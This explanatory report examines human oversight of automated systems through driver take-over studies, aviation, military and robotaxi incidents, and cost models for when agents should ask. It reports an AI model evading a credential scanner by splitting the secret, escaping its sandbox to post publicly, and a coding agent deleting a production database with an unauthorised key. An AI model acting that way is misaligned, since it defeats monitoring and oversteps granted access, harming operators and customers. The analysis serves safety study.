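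Staged release limits how many people or machines a new system can affect while its faults are still unknown. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company first gave a model that could work for very long periods to a limited group of its own staff. The model behaved in ways that earlier tests hadn't revealed. For example, when a scanner blocked a login credential, the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that follows a whole series of actions, and then restored limited access. In replays of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity.

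This takes time, and the first users bear the risk. OpenAI also made the first version of the monitor deliberately cautious, so it interrupted some work unnecessarily. Each stage also has to be a real test. Knight installed its new code on a few servers at a time over several days, but the scheme the code was written for didn't begin until 1 August, so the earlier stages couldn't show what would happen when the scheme's orders arrived.

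### Effects that outlast the stop

Some actions, such as disclosing information, can't be made reversible. The same OpenAI model was supposed to post its results only on an internal messaging service. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and posted a method for training small language models on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen and used the method, and six later record-breaking entries in the same public contest cited it. The method was harmless, but a password or a patient's diagnosis would have been just as hard to take back.

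Supporters reply that the delay can come before the commit point. An email system can hold messages for two minutes before sending them, which does little harm in most offices and gives the sender or an automatic check a chance to catch a mistake. The delay would help with the email to the wrong Alex only if somebody looked at the address during those two minutes; otherwise the salary figures would still go to the wrong person.

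Other actions are dangerous to delay. The braking car can't wait two minutes, but its designers can make it travel more slowly. At 15 metres per second instead of 30, it needs about 19 metres to stop rather than 75. If the car again fails to react to an obstacle 120 metres ahead, the supervisor has about 6.5 seconds to intervene instead of 1.3. But a 60-kilometre journey then takes 67 minutes rather than 33, and a car at half the speed of the surrounding traffic can itself be a hazard. The designers of an interceptor aimed at an incoming shell don't have this choice, because the enemy determines the shell's speed.

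Speed also brings a competitive advantage. A trading firm that waits five seconds to check each order will lose business to one that doesn't. Exchanges can address this well by imposing the delay on everybody. During the pause in E-mini trading, no firm could gain by being faster. But the rule has to cover every trading venue. Chilton described how, on the day of the Flash Crash, traders exploiting price differences moved to other venues and spread the disruption within minutes. The market-wide halts now apply to all US stock exchanges at once.

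No body can pause all AI developers at once, as an exchange can pause its traders, and armies have even less reason to trust each other to wait. A company can still slow down alone for a while. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* reported that OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks in 2026 to strengthen its security and monitoring, and said its largest planned run of that kind would stay on hold. Smaller-scale training continued, so this is weak evidence that a company would accept a delay long enough to lose its lead. But much of what agents do involves no race. For example, keeping deleted files for another month puts a firm at no competitive disadvantage beyond the cost of storage.

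## Can people intervene in time, and well enough?

Supporters of human approval expect people to catch mistakes often enough to justify the wait. Protection engineers won't rely on people to do this until tests show they can. Driving offers the most evidence because researchers have spent years timing people as they take over from automated cars.

### How long drivers take to respond

In a typical experiment, a volunteer reads or plays a game in a driving simulator while the car drives itself. An alarm sounds or an obstacle appears, and the researchers measure how long the volunteer takes to brake, steer or press a button. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 of these studies, with 4,556 participants. They collected 520 average times, each for one group of drivers under one set of conditions, and their mean was 2.72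 seconds.

The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Urgency explains part of the difference:

| Urgency | Typical situation | Average take-over time |
|---|---|---|
| High | A collision is 8 seconds away or less | 2.25 s |
| Medium | A collision is 8 to 15 seconds away | 3.03 s |
| Low | No collision is in prospect, or it is at least 15 seconds away | 3.95 s |

The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry, so a long take-over time can mean that drivers chose to wait. The figure for urgent situations is a better guide to how quickly people can take over. The supervisor of the braking car had only 1.3 seconds, and even a driver who took 2.25 seconds would start braking almost a second too late.

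In experiments, holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds on average. At 30 metres per second, the car covers 40 metres in that time, slightly more than the distance the supervisor had to intervene. Watching or reading something on a fixed screen added only 0.29 seconds, so much of the delay may come from putting the device down.

Drivers were also one second faster the second time they took over. Volunteers in an experiment usually know that something will happen, whereas a commuter whose car has driven itself without trouble for six months has little reason to expect it. Nearly all the studies also used simulators. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) calculated an average of just 1.14 seconds from 1,143 take-overs that four vehicle manufacturers had recorded. The people in those cars may well have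 been test drivers whose job was to watch for trouble, so ordinary drivers could take longer.

### Why the average misleads

Suppose 100 drivers each have 7 seconds to take over before a crash. Ninety of them take 2 seconds and ten take 9 seconds. Their average is

$$\frac{90 \times 2 + 10 \times 9}{100} = 2.7 \text{ seconds}$$

which is almost exactly the average that Zhang and colleagues found, and ten of the drivers crash. If a better alarm cut the fast drivers' time to 1.5 seconds, the average would fall to 2.25 seconds and the same ten would still crash. An alarm that helped only the slow drivers, bringing them down to 6 seconds, would prevent every crash while lowering the average by just 0.3 seconds.

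Real take-over times are skewed this way, with most drivers taking over quickly and a few taking far longer. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites earlier research in which drivers who were in no danger took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds that Zhang and colleagues report describes how much the averages of different groups varied, not how much individual drivers did. Adding three standard deviations to the mean gives about 7 seconds, but a designer can't conclude from this that 7 seconds is enough for practically everyone, because a group's average could include a driver who took 12. Conditions that raised the average also tended to increase the spread among individual drivers, so anything that slows people down in general probably also produces more very slow responses.

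### Taking the wheel and driving well

These experiments measure the time until the driver first brakes or steers, but the danger may still be growing at that point. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 recordings of drivers taking over from driver-assistance systems on real roads. These systems steer and control speed while the driver supervises. The drivers usually took over without a request from the car, so the recordings don't give a response time, but they do show what happened after the takeover.

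In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5 per cent of these cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the assistance switched off than in the five seconds before. About a quarter of the conflicts remained unresolved after five seconds.

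This doesn't mean that the drivers made things worse. Take a car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second, so that the time to collision is 4 seconds. Slowing by 0.63 metres per second squared relative to the car ahead is just enough to avoid hitting it. But the time to collision starts to rise only if the driver slows by more than

$$\frac{c^2}{s} = \frac{5^2}{20} = 1.25 \text{ metres per second squared}$$

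where $c$ is the closing speed and $s$ is the gap. A driver who slows by 1 metre per second squared will therefore avoid the crash even though the time to collision keeps falling at first. The road data can't show how the assistance would have handled the same situations either. They do show that a driver needs time after taking control as well as before, and a study that stops the clock at the first touch of the brake leaves this out.

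*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports a simulator study of how much time drivers need to take over control. The 57 drivers were travelling at 100 km/h when they were asked to take over, 7 seconds before a collision, and they had to change lanes to avoid it. In heavier traffic, they braked harder, came closer to a collision and were less satisfied with their performance. Takeovers were safest and most comfortable when drivers had about 5 to 6 seconds left after resuming control.

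With a take-over time of 2.7 seconds, that adds up to about 8 seconds, more than the 7 that drivers get in many experiments. A driver who took 6 seconds to take over would need nearly 12 in total, and a car at 100 km/h travels over 300 metres in that time. The car would have to recognise from that distance that it couldn't handle a problem ahead. Liang and colleagues also warn in their review that drivers may take very early requests for false alarms.

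### Ten seconds' notice

Regulators have had to choose a number. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists and with a barrier between the two directions of traffic. While the system is on, it must do the driving itself, and the driver may do other things. When it needs the driver back, the sequence is as follows:

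1. The car asks the driver to take over and normally keeps driving.
2. If the driver hasn't responded, the request becomes more insistent after 4 seconds at the latest.
3. If there is still no response, the car brings itself to a stop, but it may not start doing so until at least 10 seconds after the request.

Ten seconds compares fairly well with the measurements. A driver who takes over after 2.7 seconds has more than 7 left, which is above the 5 to 6 that worked best in the simulator, but one who takes 6 seconds has only 4. Under the regulation, not every driver has to be fast enough, because the car stops itself if nobody responds.

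The road ahead may not stay clear for the full ten seconds. For something the car knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it if the driver does not respond. At 130 km/h this takes 524 metres, of which the car travels 361 during the ten seconds and 163 while braking at 4 metres per second squared. For an unexpected event, the car does not have to issue the request until it detects the problem. If a load falls off a lorry 100 metres ahead, the car will reach it in less than 3 seconds at the same speed, and the regulation requires the car itself to make the emergency manoeuvre.

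The car must also check that the driver is available by detecting at least two signs, such as blinking or head movement, within the last 30 seconds. These signs are good evidence that the driver is awake, but much weaker evidence that the driver would understand a sudden problem.

### The four seconds Boeing assumed

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when a design relies on people to respond faster than they do. The aircraft had a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. It was meant to act when the nose pointed too high relative to the oncoming air, but a single faulty sensor could set it off. If the pilots corrected the movement with the switches on their controls and the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

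Boeing had to classify how serious an unwanted activation would be. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reports in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing assumed pilots would readily recognise the problem, immediately relieve the extra force on the controls, and follow a memorised procedure if necessary. That procedure included cutting power to the motor that moved the tail. Boeing put the time needed at 4 seconds or less, which helped place the failure in the less severe "major" category, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*.

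The category determined how much protection the design needed, so an optimistic guess about the pilots reduced the safeguards for the occasions when the guess was wrong. Boeing had evidence against that guess. CBS News, citing a congressional committee's findings, reported that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to the fault and described the result as "catastrophic". Six internal reports mentioned the result, but nobody told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

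Boeing's simulator tests for the classification were also easier than the real emergency. The testers moved the tail as MCAS would have, without simulating the faulty sensor. In flight, that sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the pilot's control column to warn that the aircraft is about to lose lift, and produced warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to find one fault amid several alarms, most of which indicated other problems. The NTSB found that the FAA's guidance did not clearly direct manufacturers to allow for several alarms at once.

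The flights themselves went as follows:

| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the crash | Countered several nose-down movements, then cut power to the tail motor. The captain restored it, the problem returned, and he cut it again | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Countered more than 20 movements in six minutes, but not fully at the end | All 189 people on board died |
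| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | Partly countered the first movement and fully countered the second, then cut the power. It appears to have come back on shortly before the crash | All 157 people on board died |

The Ethiopian captain began to correct the first movement about three seconds after it ended. This was quick, but the aircraft remained out of balance and the crew had to keep pulling on the controls. The Lion Air crew responded repeatedly for six minutes without identifying the cause. More time to intervene would have helped them only if they had also understood the problem better.

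The crashes are strong evidence against any design that names a person as the backup without testing how that person handles the whole emergency. Reactor designers, by comparison, allow at least several minutes before they count on an operator's action. The crashes are still a poor argument for letting machines act alone, since the machine was acting on a false reading and people were trying to stop it.

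### Trusting the label

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, and showed it heading for the battery. The Patriot crew checked for the signal that identifies friendly aircraft, received none, and fired in self-defence.

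ARI says the crew had less than ten seconds to decide, but the British Ministry of Defence, in its 2004 summary of its inquiry, says they had about a minute. If the Ministry is right, lack of time was only part of the problem. The computer's criteria for that kind of missile were very broad because they covered weapons from all over the world, rather than the ones Iraq was likely to have. The battery's own communications equipment hadn't arrived, so the crew couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. They had also learned to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

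Less than two weeks later, another Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators were trained to trust the software. That approach might suit defending against a heavy missile attack, but this war involved far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles.

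A person asked to approve a machine's decision needs a way to find out that the machine is wrong. The Patriot crew's main source of information was the computer they were supposed to check. ARI's five-second minimum would not have helped if they had spent the five seconds looking at the same label. A minute would have been much more useful with a working link to headquarters, where somebody might have known about the Tornado.

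### When everyone asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. At a dark signal, Waymo's driverless cars follow the rule that everyone must stop and take turns, but occasionally a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers, and the company eventually paused the service.

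An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. A fleet has 3,000 cars and 50 assistants, who need 30 seconds for each request, so together they can answer 100 a minute. On an ordinary day each car asks for help once every two hours. That makes 25 requests a minute, and the assistants are idle three-quarters of the time. Then the lights go out and each car asks every 20 minutes, which makes 150 requests a minute. After 20 minutes the number waiting is

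$$(150 - 100) \times 20 = 1{,}000$$

and a car that asks now will wait 10 minutes for a 30-second answer. If demand then returns to normal, the assistants need another 13 minutes to clear the queue. (A stranded car would stop making new requests, so a real queue would grow more slowly, but only because so many cars had stopped moving.)

The assistants in this example worked as quickly and carefully as usual. The company seemed to have plenty of them because it had compared their capacity with average demand, but a power cut makes all the cars need help at the same time. Another 25 assistants would have prevented the queue, but they would have had almost nothing to do for the rest of the year.

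The order in which assistants answer matters too. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noted that some cars were blocking others. If 100 of the 1,000 waiting cars are holding up the rest, answering those 100 first takes one minute, but reaching them all in order of arrival could take ten. Smith also suggested, calling it speculation, that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays escalate beyond what a staff shortage would cause.

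Waymo's remedy is to have its cars request human confirmation less often. It said it had introduced the requests out of caution during its early deployment, and it is now giving cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Whether letting the cars act alone more often makes them safer depends on how often the assistants had been correcting them, which Waymo's account doesn't include. If the assistants nearly always agreed with the car, the requests were causing jams for little benefit. The assistants also make mistakes, such as a wrong answer about a school bus.

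### Approving without checking

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with suggestions from an AI system, some of them wrong. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Most approval screens for AI agents also make correcting harder than accepting, since accepting a request takes one click and rejecting it means working out what the agent should have done instead.

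Long use of a machine may also weaken the skill a reviewer needs. In a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, clinicians were about 6 per cent worse at finding tumours without AI after three months of working with it. This is one study of one task, but it is worrying for any plan that relies on people to step in on the rare occasions when the machine fails.

Automation bias reduces $q$, the chance that a reviewer catches an error. In the earlier example of £100,000 payments, a reviewer who catches 5% of errors instead of 50% saves £25 per payment instead of £250, but the review delays each payment just as long.

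Approval fatigue has the same effect, but it is hard to detect from an agent's records. Suppose an agent makes 2,000 requests, of which 10 are wrong. A careful reviewer who catches five of the wrong ones approves 1,995 requests, or 99.75 per cent. A reviewer who clicks "approve" without reading approves all 2,000. A company can't tell from an approval rate close to 100 per cent whether its reviewers are careful and its agent is good, or whether nobody is reading the requests.

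Time spent on each request is slightly better evidence. Nobody can check a 40-line change to a payroll program in one second, so a reviewer who approves it that quickly almost certainly hasn't read it. A 30-second approval is ambiguous, because the reviewer might have spent that time answering the phone. Some approvals involve no person at all, such as those an agent gave through a technical lead's account.

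The most direct test is to mix requests the company knows are wrong in with real ones, and make sure that approving them has no effect. If reviewers stop 12 out of 40, they are catching about 30 per cent. Bengio and colleagues mention similar "reliance drills", which test whether employees depend too heavily on an AI system. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because a reviewer who spots a £9 million payment to a stranger may still miss a £900 payment to the wrong supplier.

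### What to measure

For a particular system, most of this disagreement could give way to measurement. A person's intervention succeeds only if it comes in time and is also the right one:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(t_{\text{response}} < t_{\text{window}}) \times P(\text{right action} \mid \text{in time})$$

If 90 per cent of supervisors respond within the intervention window and 70 per cent of those do the right thing, supervision works 63 per cent of the time. Both figures should come from tests of the people who will do the job, using faults they don't expect and every alarm that the real fault would set off. The tests should also cover the likely busiest hour, since assistants who do well with 25 requests a minute may be no help at 150.

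Measuring how often drivers take over too late requires far more people than most studies use. If 20 drivers all take over in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent (at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence). Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 drivers with no failures, and showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 with none. Many of the experiments that Zhang and colleagues collected had around 20 participants. Testing the same 20 people repeatedly doesn't solve the problem, because after the first time they know what is coming.

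A supervisor who prevents only 63 per cent of accidents is still well worth having if the designers count on no more than that, just as a late alarm in a chemical plant can still help. Designers make a mistake if they assume the supervisor will prevent every accident and therefore leave out another safeguard.

People can also intervene when the machine was right, which studies of response times don't measure. Suppose a machine makes one mistake in every 10,000 actions, and its supervisor catches half the mistakes but wrongly overrides one in every 1,000 correct actions. Over 10,000 actions, the supervisor prevents half a mistake on average and makes about ten wrong interventions. Supervision is a net benefit here only if a wrong intervention does less than a twentieth as much harm as a machine's mistake. That is probably true of refusing a payment that can be approved the next day, but it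 may not be true of grabbing the wheel at motorway speed to avoid an obstacle that isn't there.

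## What happens when the instruction, the situation or the authority to act is unclear

Autonomous systems can misread the road or their instructions, and sometimes they or their operators receive conflicting orders. The remedy for ambiguity at execution depends on what is unclear. More evidence can settle what an object on the road is, but not which of two conflicting orders to obey, so somebody has to decide that beforehand. When an instruction is vague, often only the person who gave it knows what it meant.

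Accident investigators have reconstructed a crash that followed from an unclear situation and a collision that followed from conflicting orders, both almost second by second. The evidence for the best-known case of an unclear instruction comes partly from one company founder's account.

### An object that kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had first detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, from about 107 metres away. The software then classified her in several different ways. These are the main stages:

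| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Braking needed to stop in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way | 1.8 m/s² |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | 2.0 m/s² |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | 2.7 m/s² |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | About 4 m/s² |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | About 7 m/s² |
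| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | More than 8 m/s² |

The values in the last column come from applying the stopping-distance formula to the speeds and distances in the investigation. They don't account for the time the brakes need to take effect.

A car needs to brake for a person crossing the road but not for a vehicle in the next lane. Uber's software predicted an object's path from its type and past positions, but it discarded the past positions whenever the classification changed. It therefore kept treating the woman as a new object with no history of movement, although she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the software did not by default predict that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only if it consistently tracked the person and classified them as a pedestrian.

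Her positions over the previous few seconds would have shown that she was crossing the road, whether she was a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changes. The company told investigators that its revised software would have identified her and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). That is Uber's own estimate, but the table suggests that gentle braking would have been enough at that point.

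The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but was designed to wait one second before braking. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software could check the hazard and look for another path, or the supervisor in the driver's seat could take over. But the car didn't alert her until 0.2 seconds before impact. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the crash.

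By then the car could no longer avoid her. Uber hadn't designed the software to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe, so the software planned only a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The NTSB accepted that a brief delay can be technically reasonable in an experimental system that makes many errors. It objected to combining the delay with a rule against braking hard when a crash was unavoidable, and to the lack of other protection. Uber's modified Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, but Uber had switched it off to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that this braking system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

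The delay would also have mattered less if it had come earlier. A one-second pause starting 3.9 seconds before impact would have raised the braking needed from 2.7 to about 3.7 metres per second squared, well within the 7 that Uber allowed. The actual pause started 1.2 seconds before impact, about 0.3 seconds after the last chance to stop, so it could only make the crash worse.

### Two orders at once

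On 1 July 2002 a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 airliner collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigation agency (BFU), describes how the two crews came to follow different authorities.

Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft. When a collision is close, the two aircraft's systems coordinate, and one orders its crew to climb while the other orders its crew to descend. The air traffic controller was working alone at two workstations and noticed the conflict late. The last 43 seconds went as follows:

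1. The controller told the Tupolev crew to descend quickly, 43 seconds before the collision.
2. About 35 seconds before the collision, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing crew obeyed. The Tupolev crew had already begun to descend.
3. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down.
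4. The controller, who didn't know about the TCAS orders, repeated the instruction to descend. He also told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left.
5. With 13 seconds left, the Boeing crew reported that they were descending on a TCAS order. Another aircraft was calling the controller at the same time, and he didn't take in the report.
6. TCAS told the Tupolev crew to climb faster, 8 seconds before the collision. They were still descending.

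In the Überlingen mid-air collision, the controller's instruction and the orders from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, were all clear. The BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, found that the controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS hadn't reacted. According to a BFU statement quoted in MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, the aircraft would also have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS.

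The rules did not settle which order took priority. Under international procedures, pilots were to use their best judgement. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, and the Tupolev's operations manual gave the controller the highest priority. The Boeing's operator, by contrast, had based its training on US guidance that clearly stated what to do after a TCAS order. International rules contained an adequate warning about flying contrary to a TCAS order, but in a volume made up mainly of technical specifications.

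The Tupolev crew could not safely have stopped to check with the controller. The BFU argued in its *Investigation Report May 2004* that doing so after a TCAS order could use up the time left to avoid the collision. The controller couldn't have given a well-informed answer either, because his radar screen didn't show the Boeing descending until 20 seconds before impact.

In July 2002, Japanese investigators asked for a rule that pilots follow TCAS over a controller's instructions, after a near-collision between two airliners in 2001. The BFU recommended the same rule that October. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, changed its regulations in November 2003 to give TCAS precedence, according to MiGFlug. Any rule requiring both crews to obey the same authority would have prevented the Überlingen collision. Putting TCAS first makes sense because it coordinates the two aircraft directly, while a controller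 may not know what TCAS has instructed the crews to do.

### A test task and a live database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which held the live data those firms relied on. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes the incident, which took nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It found that some login details didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It used an access key from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses, but the key also allowed deletions.

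Railway, the cloud company that stored the data, confirmed that the agent had found the key on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The key gave access to everything in the account, and the deletion took effect immediately. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to such deletions. The nine-second figure and the details of the agent's task come from Crane. Cursor and Anthropic had made no statement when Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) appeared a few days later.

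Crane at first wrote that the newest usable backup was three months old. But Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and by 27 April Crane had announced that the data was back. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive both said the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in touch. The data had not been restored by the Saturday after the deletion, when people arrived to collect cars and, by Crane's account, the rental firms had no record of who they were.

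When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This plausibly describes the ambiguity but is weak evidence about the cause. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that AI systems generate such explanations from patterns in their training data and the conversation, and that agents can tell users what they seem to want to hear.

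The agent's reply also quoted one of its rules, which banned destructive "git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks changes to code, so the rule's wording didn't cover deleting a storage volume, though any programmer would see that a rule meant to prevent accidental destruction of code should protect a customer database too. Similarly, the access key allowed more than Crane had created it to do. Crane concluded that such rules are only advice to the model and that the systems the agent uses have to enforce the limits.

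### What speed, absence and copying add

People usually investigate an unclear order before acting on it. A fast machine may not have time to do that, and waiting for more evidence becomes riskier as the deadline approaches. In Tempe, each extra observation gave the software more information about the woman's path, but the time it took increased the braking needed to avoid her.

An odd order can't be noticed by a person if nobody is watching. A colleague who saw someone about to delete storage over a login problem would probably have asked why. Calling a person in later is a poor substitute. *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Frizell and Weir, 2024) examines this problem on highly automated warships. The automation deals with the easy situations and hands over the most complicated ones to somebody who hasn't been following events and may be out of practice. A person's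 average record can therefore be a misleading guide to how well they will handle the cases a machine sends them.

Systems that run the same software can all misread an unclear instruction in the same way. Suppose drivers misread a confusing road sign one time in 50. If 1,000 drivers judge it independently, about 20 will get it wrong. If 1,000 cars run the same software, and that software has a one-in-50 chance of misreading the sign, probably none will get it wrong, but there is a one-in-50 chance that they all will. The average number of errors is the same, but emergency services can cope with 20 errors far more easily than 1,000.

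Shared software should at least be easier to correct, because one update can reach every car, but the update has to work. From the start of the 2025–26 school year, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's driverless cars were illegally passing school buses that had stopped for children. In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software, but more incidents followed in January, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The safety engineer Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads while school buses were running, and that the company refused.

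### The question in Austin

One of the January incidents shows how asking a person can make things worse. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody inside came towards a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop signs extended. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop signs still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, one of them directly behind the Waymo, but nobody crashed.

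The car had correctly stopped, and it drove on only after a human assistant gave it the wrong answer. The NTSB's preliminary findings don't explain the mistake. The assistant may have had a poor view or answered carelessly.

The design also seems to have given the answer too much weight. To see why, suppose the car's sensors indicate a 90 per cent chance that the signals are active, and assistants answer wrongly 5 per cent of the time. A "No" can come from an assistant who is wrong about active signals or one who is right about inactive signals. The chance that the signals are active after a "No" is

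$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.05}{0.90 \times 0.05 + 0.10 \times 0.95} \approx 0.32$$

This is much lower than 90 per cent, but still far too high for the car to drive past children. If a second assistant, judging independently, also said "No", the chance would fall to about 2 per cent. A better design would combine the person's answer with what the sensors show, and keep the car still while the two disagree.

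### When asking pays

Whether a machine should ask depends on how often it would be wrong alone, how often the person would be wrong, and what the delay costs. Suppose the likelier reading is right with probability $p$, the person errs with probability $q$, a wrong action costs $L$ and the delay costs $c$. Acting on the likelier reading has an expected cost of $(1-p)L$. Asking and following the answer has an expected cost of $qL + c$. Asking is therefore worthwhile only when

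$$c < (1 - p - q)L$$

Take an agent that has to choose between two readings of a purchase order. The likelier reading is right 98 per cent of the time, and the manager who could settle the question errs 1 per cent of the time. A wrong purchase costs £100,000 and the delay costs £500. The right-hand side is

$$(1 - 0.98 - 0.01) \times 100{,}000 = 1{,}000$$

so asking is worth it. It reduces the average cost from £2,000 to £1,500.

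The margin is small, though. If the manager errs 2 per cent of the time, the right-hand side is zero, and asking gains nothing even if the answer comes instantly. The same happens if the agent improves to being right 99 per cent of the time while the manager still errs 1 per cent of the time. A software update may therefore remove the benefit of consulting a person.

Asking is much more valuable if the agent can tell which cases are doubtful. Imagine 1,000 purchases that would include 20 errors if the agent never asked, with 18 of those errors among 40 purchases that the agent has marked as doubtful. The costs would be:

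| Policy | Cost of delays | Expected cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | £0 | £2,000,000 | £2,000,000 |
| Ask every time | £500,000 | £1,000,000 | £1,500,000 |
| Ask about the 40 doubtful purchases | £20,000 | £240,000 | £260,000 |

Frizell and Weir's point suggests that the manager would do worse on the doubtful purchases than on ordinary ones. But even if the manager got 10 per cent of them wrong, the last policy would cost only £620,000.

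The formula assumes that both mistakes are equally bad, but in Austin an unnecessary wait behind a school bus would waste a minute, while an illegal pass could kill a child. If the wait costs £1 and an illegal pass costs £10,000 on average (most of them hurt nobody), the car should wait whenever the chance of active signals is above one in 10,000. An assistant who errs one time in 20 can't be that certain. The car would have done better to wait until the bus folded in its stop signs, and to ask the assistant only if it had waited so long that the bus might have broken down.

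### When the answer comes too late

An answer is useful only if it arrives before the commit point. Let $a$ be the chance that it does, and suppose the machine otherwise acts on the likelier reading at the last moment. Asking is then worthwhile only when

$$c < a(1 - p - q)L$$

In the purchase example, if the manager replies in time in only 40 per cent of cases, the right-hand side falls to £400. This is less than the £500 cost of asking, so the agent should act without asking. A backlog of requests, like the one during the San Francisco power cut, lowers $a$ for every car that asks.

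If no answer can arrive in time, $a$ is zero and asking can do harm but no good. If waiting causes the harm, as with the incoming shell, the delay is as harmful as a wrong action. Since $1 - p - q$ can't exceed 1, no human adviser, however reliable, would make asking worthwhile. In Tempe, a question sent 1.2 seconds before the crash would have been useless even to an attentive supervisor.

### Whether AI agents ask

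AI agents often have time to ask about an unclear task, but recent experiments suggest that they usually carry on without asking. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 48 computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions and transcribing audio. Each task came in a complete version and in versions where the goal, the context or the constraints were vague or missing. They tested five models, each in four harnesses (the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs.

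| Instruction | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Did both, if someone had answered its questions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
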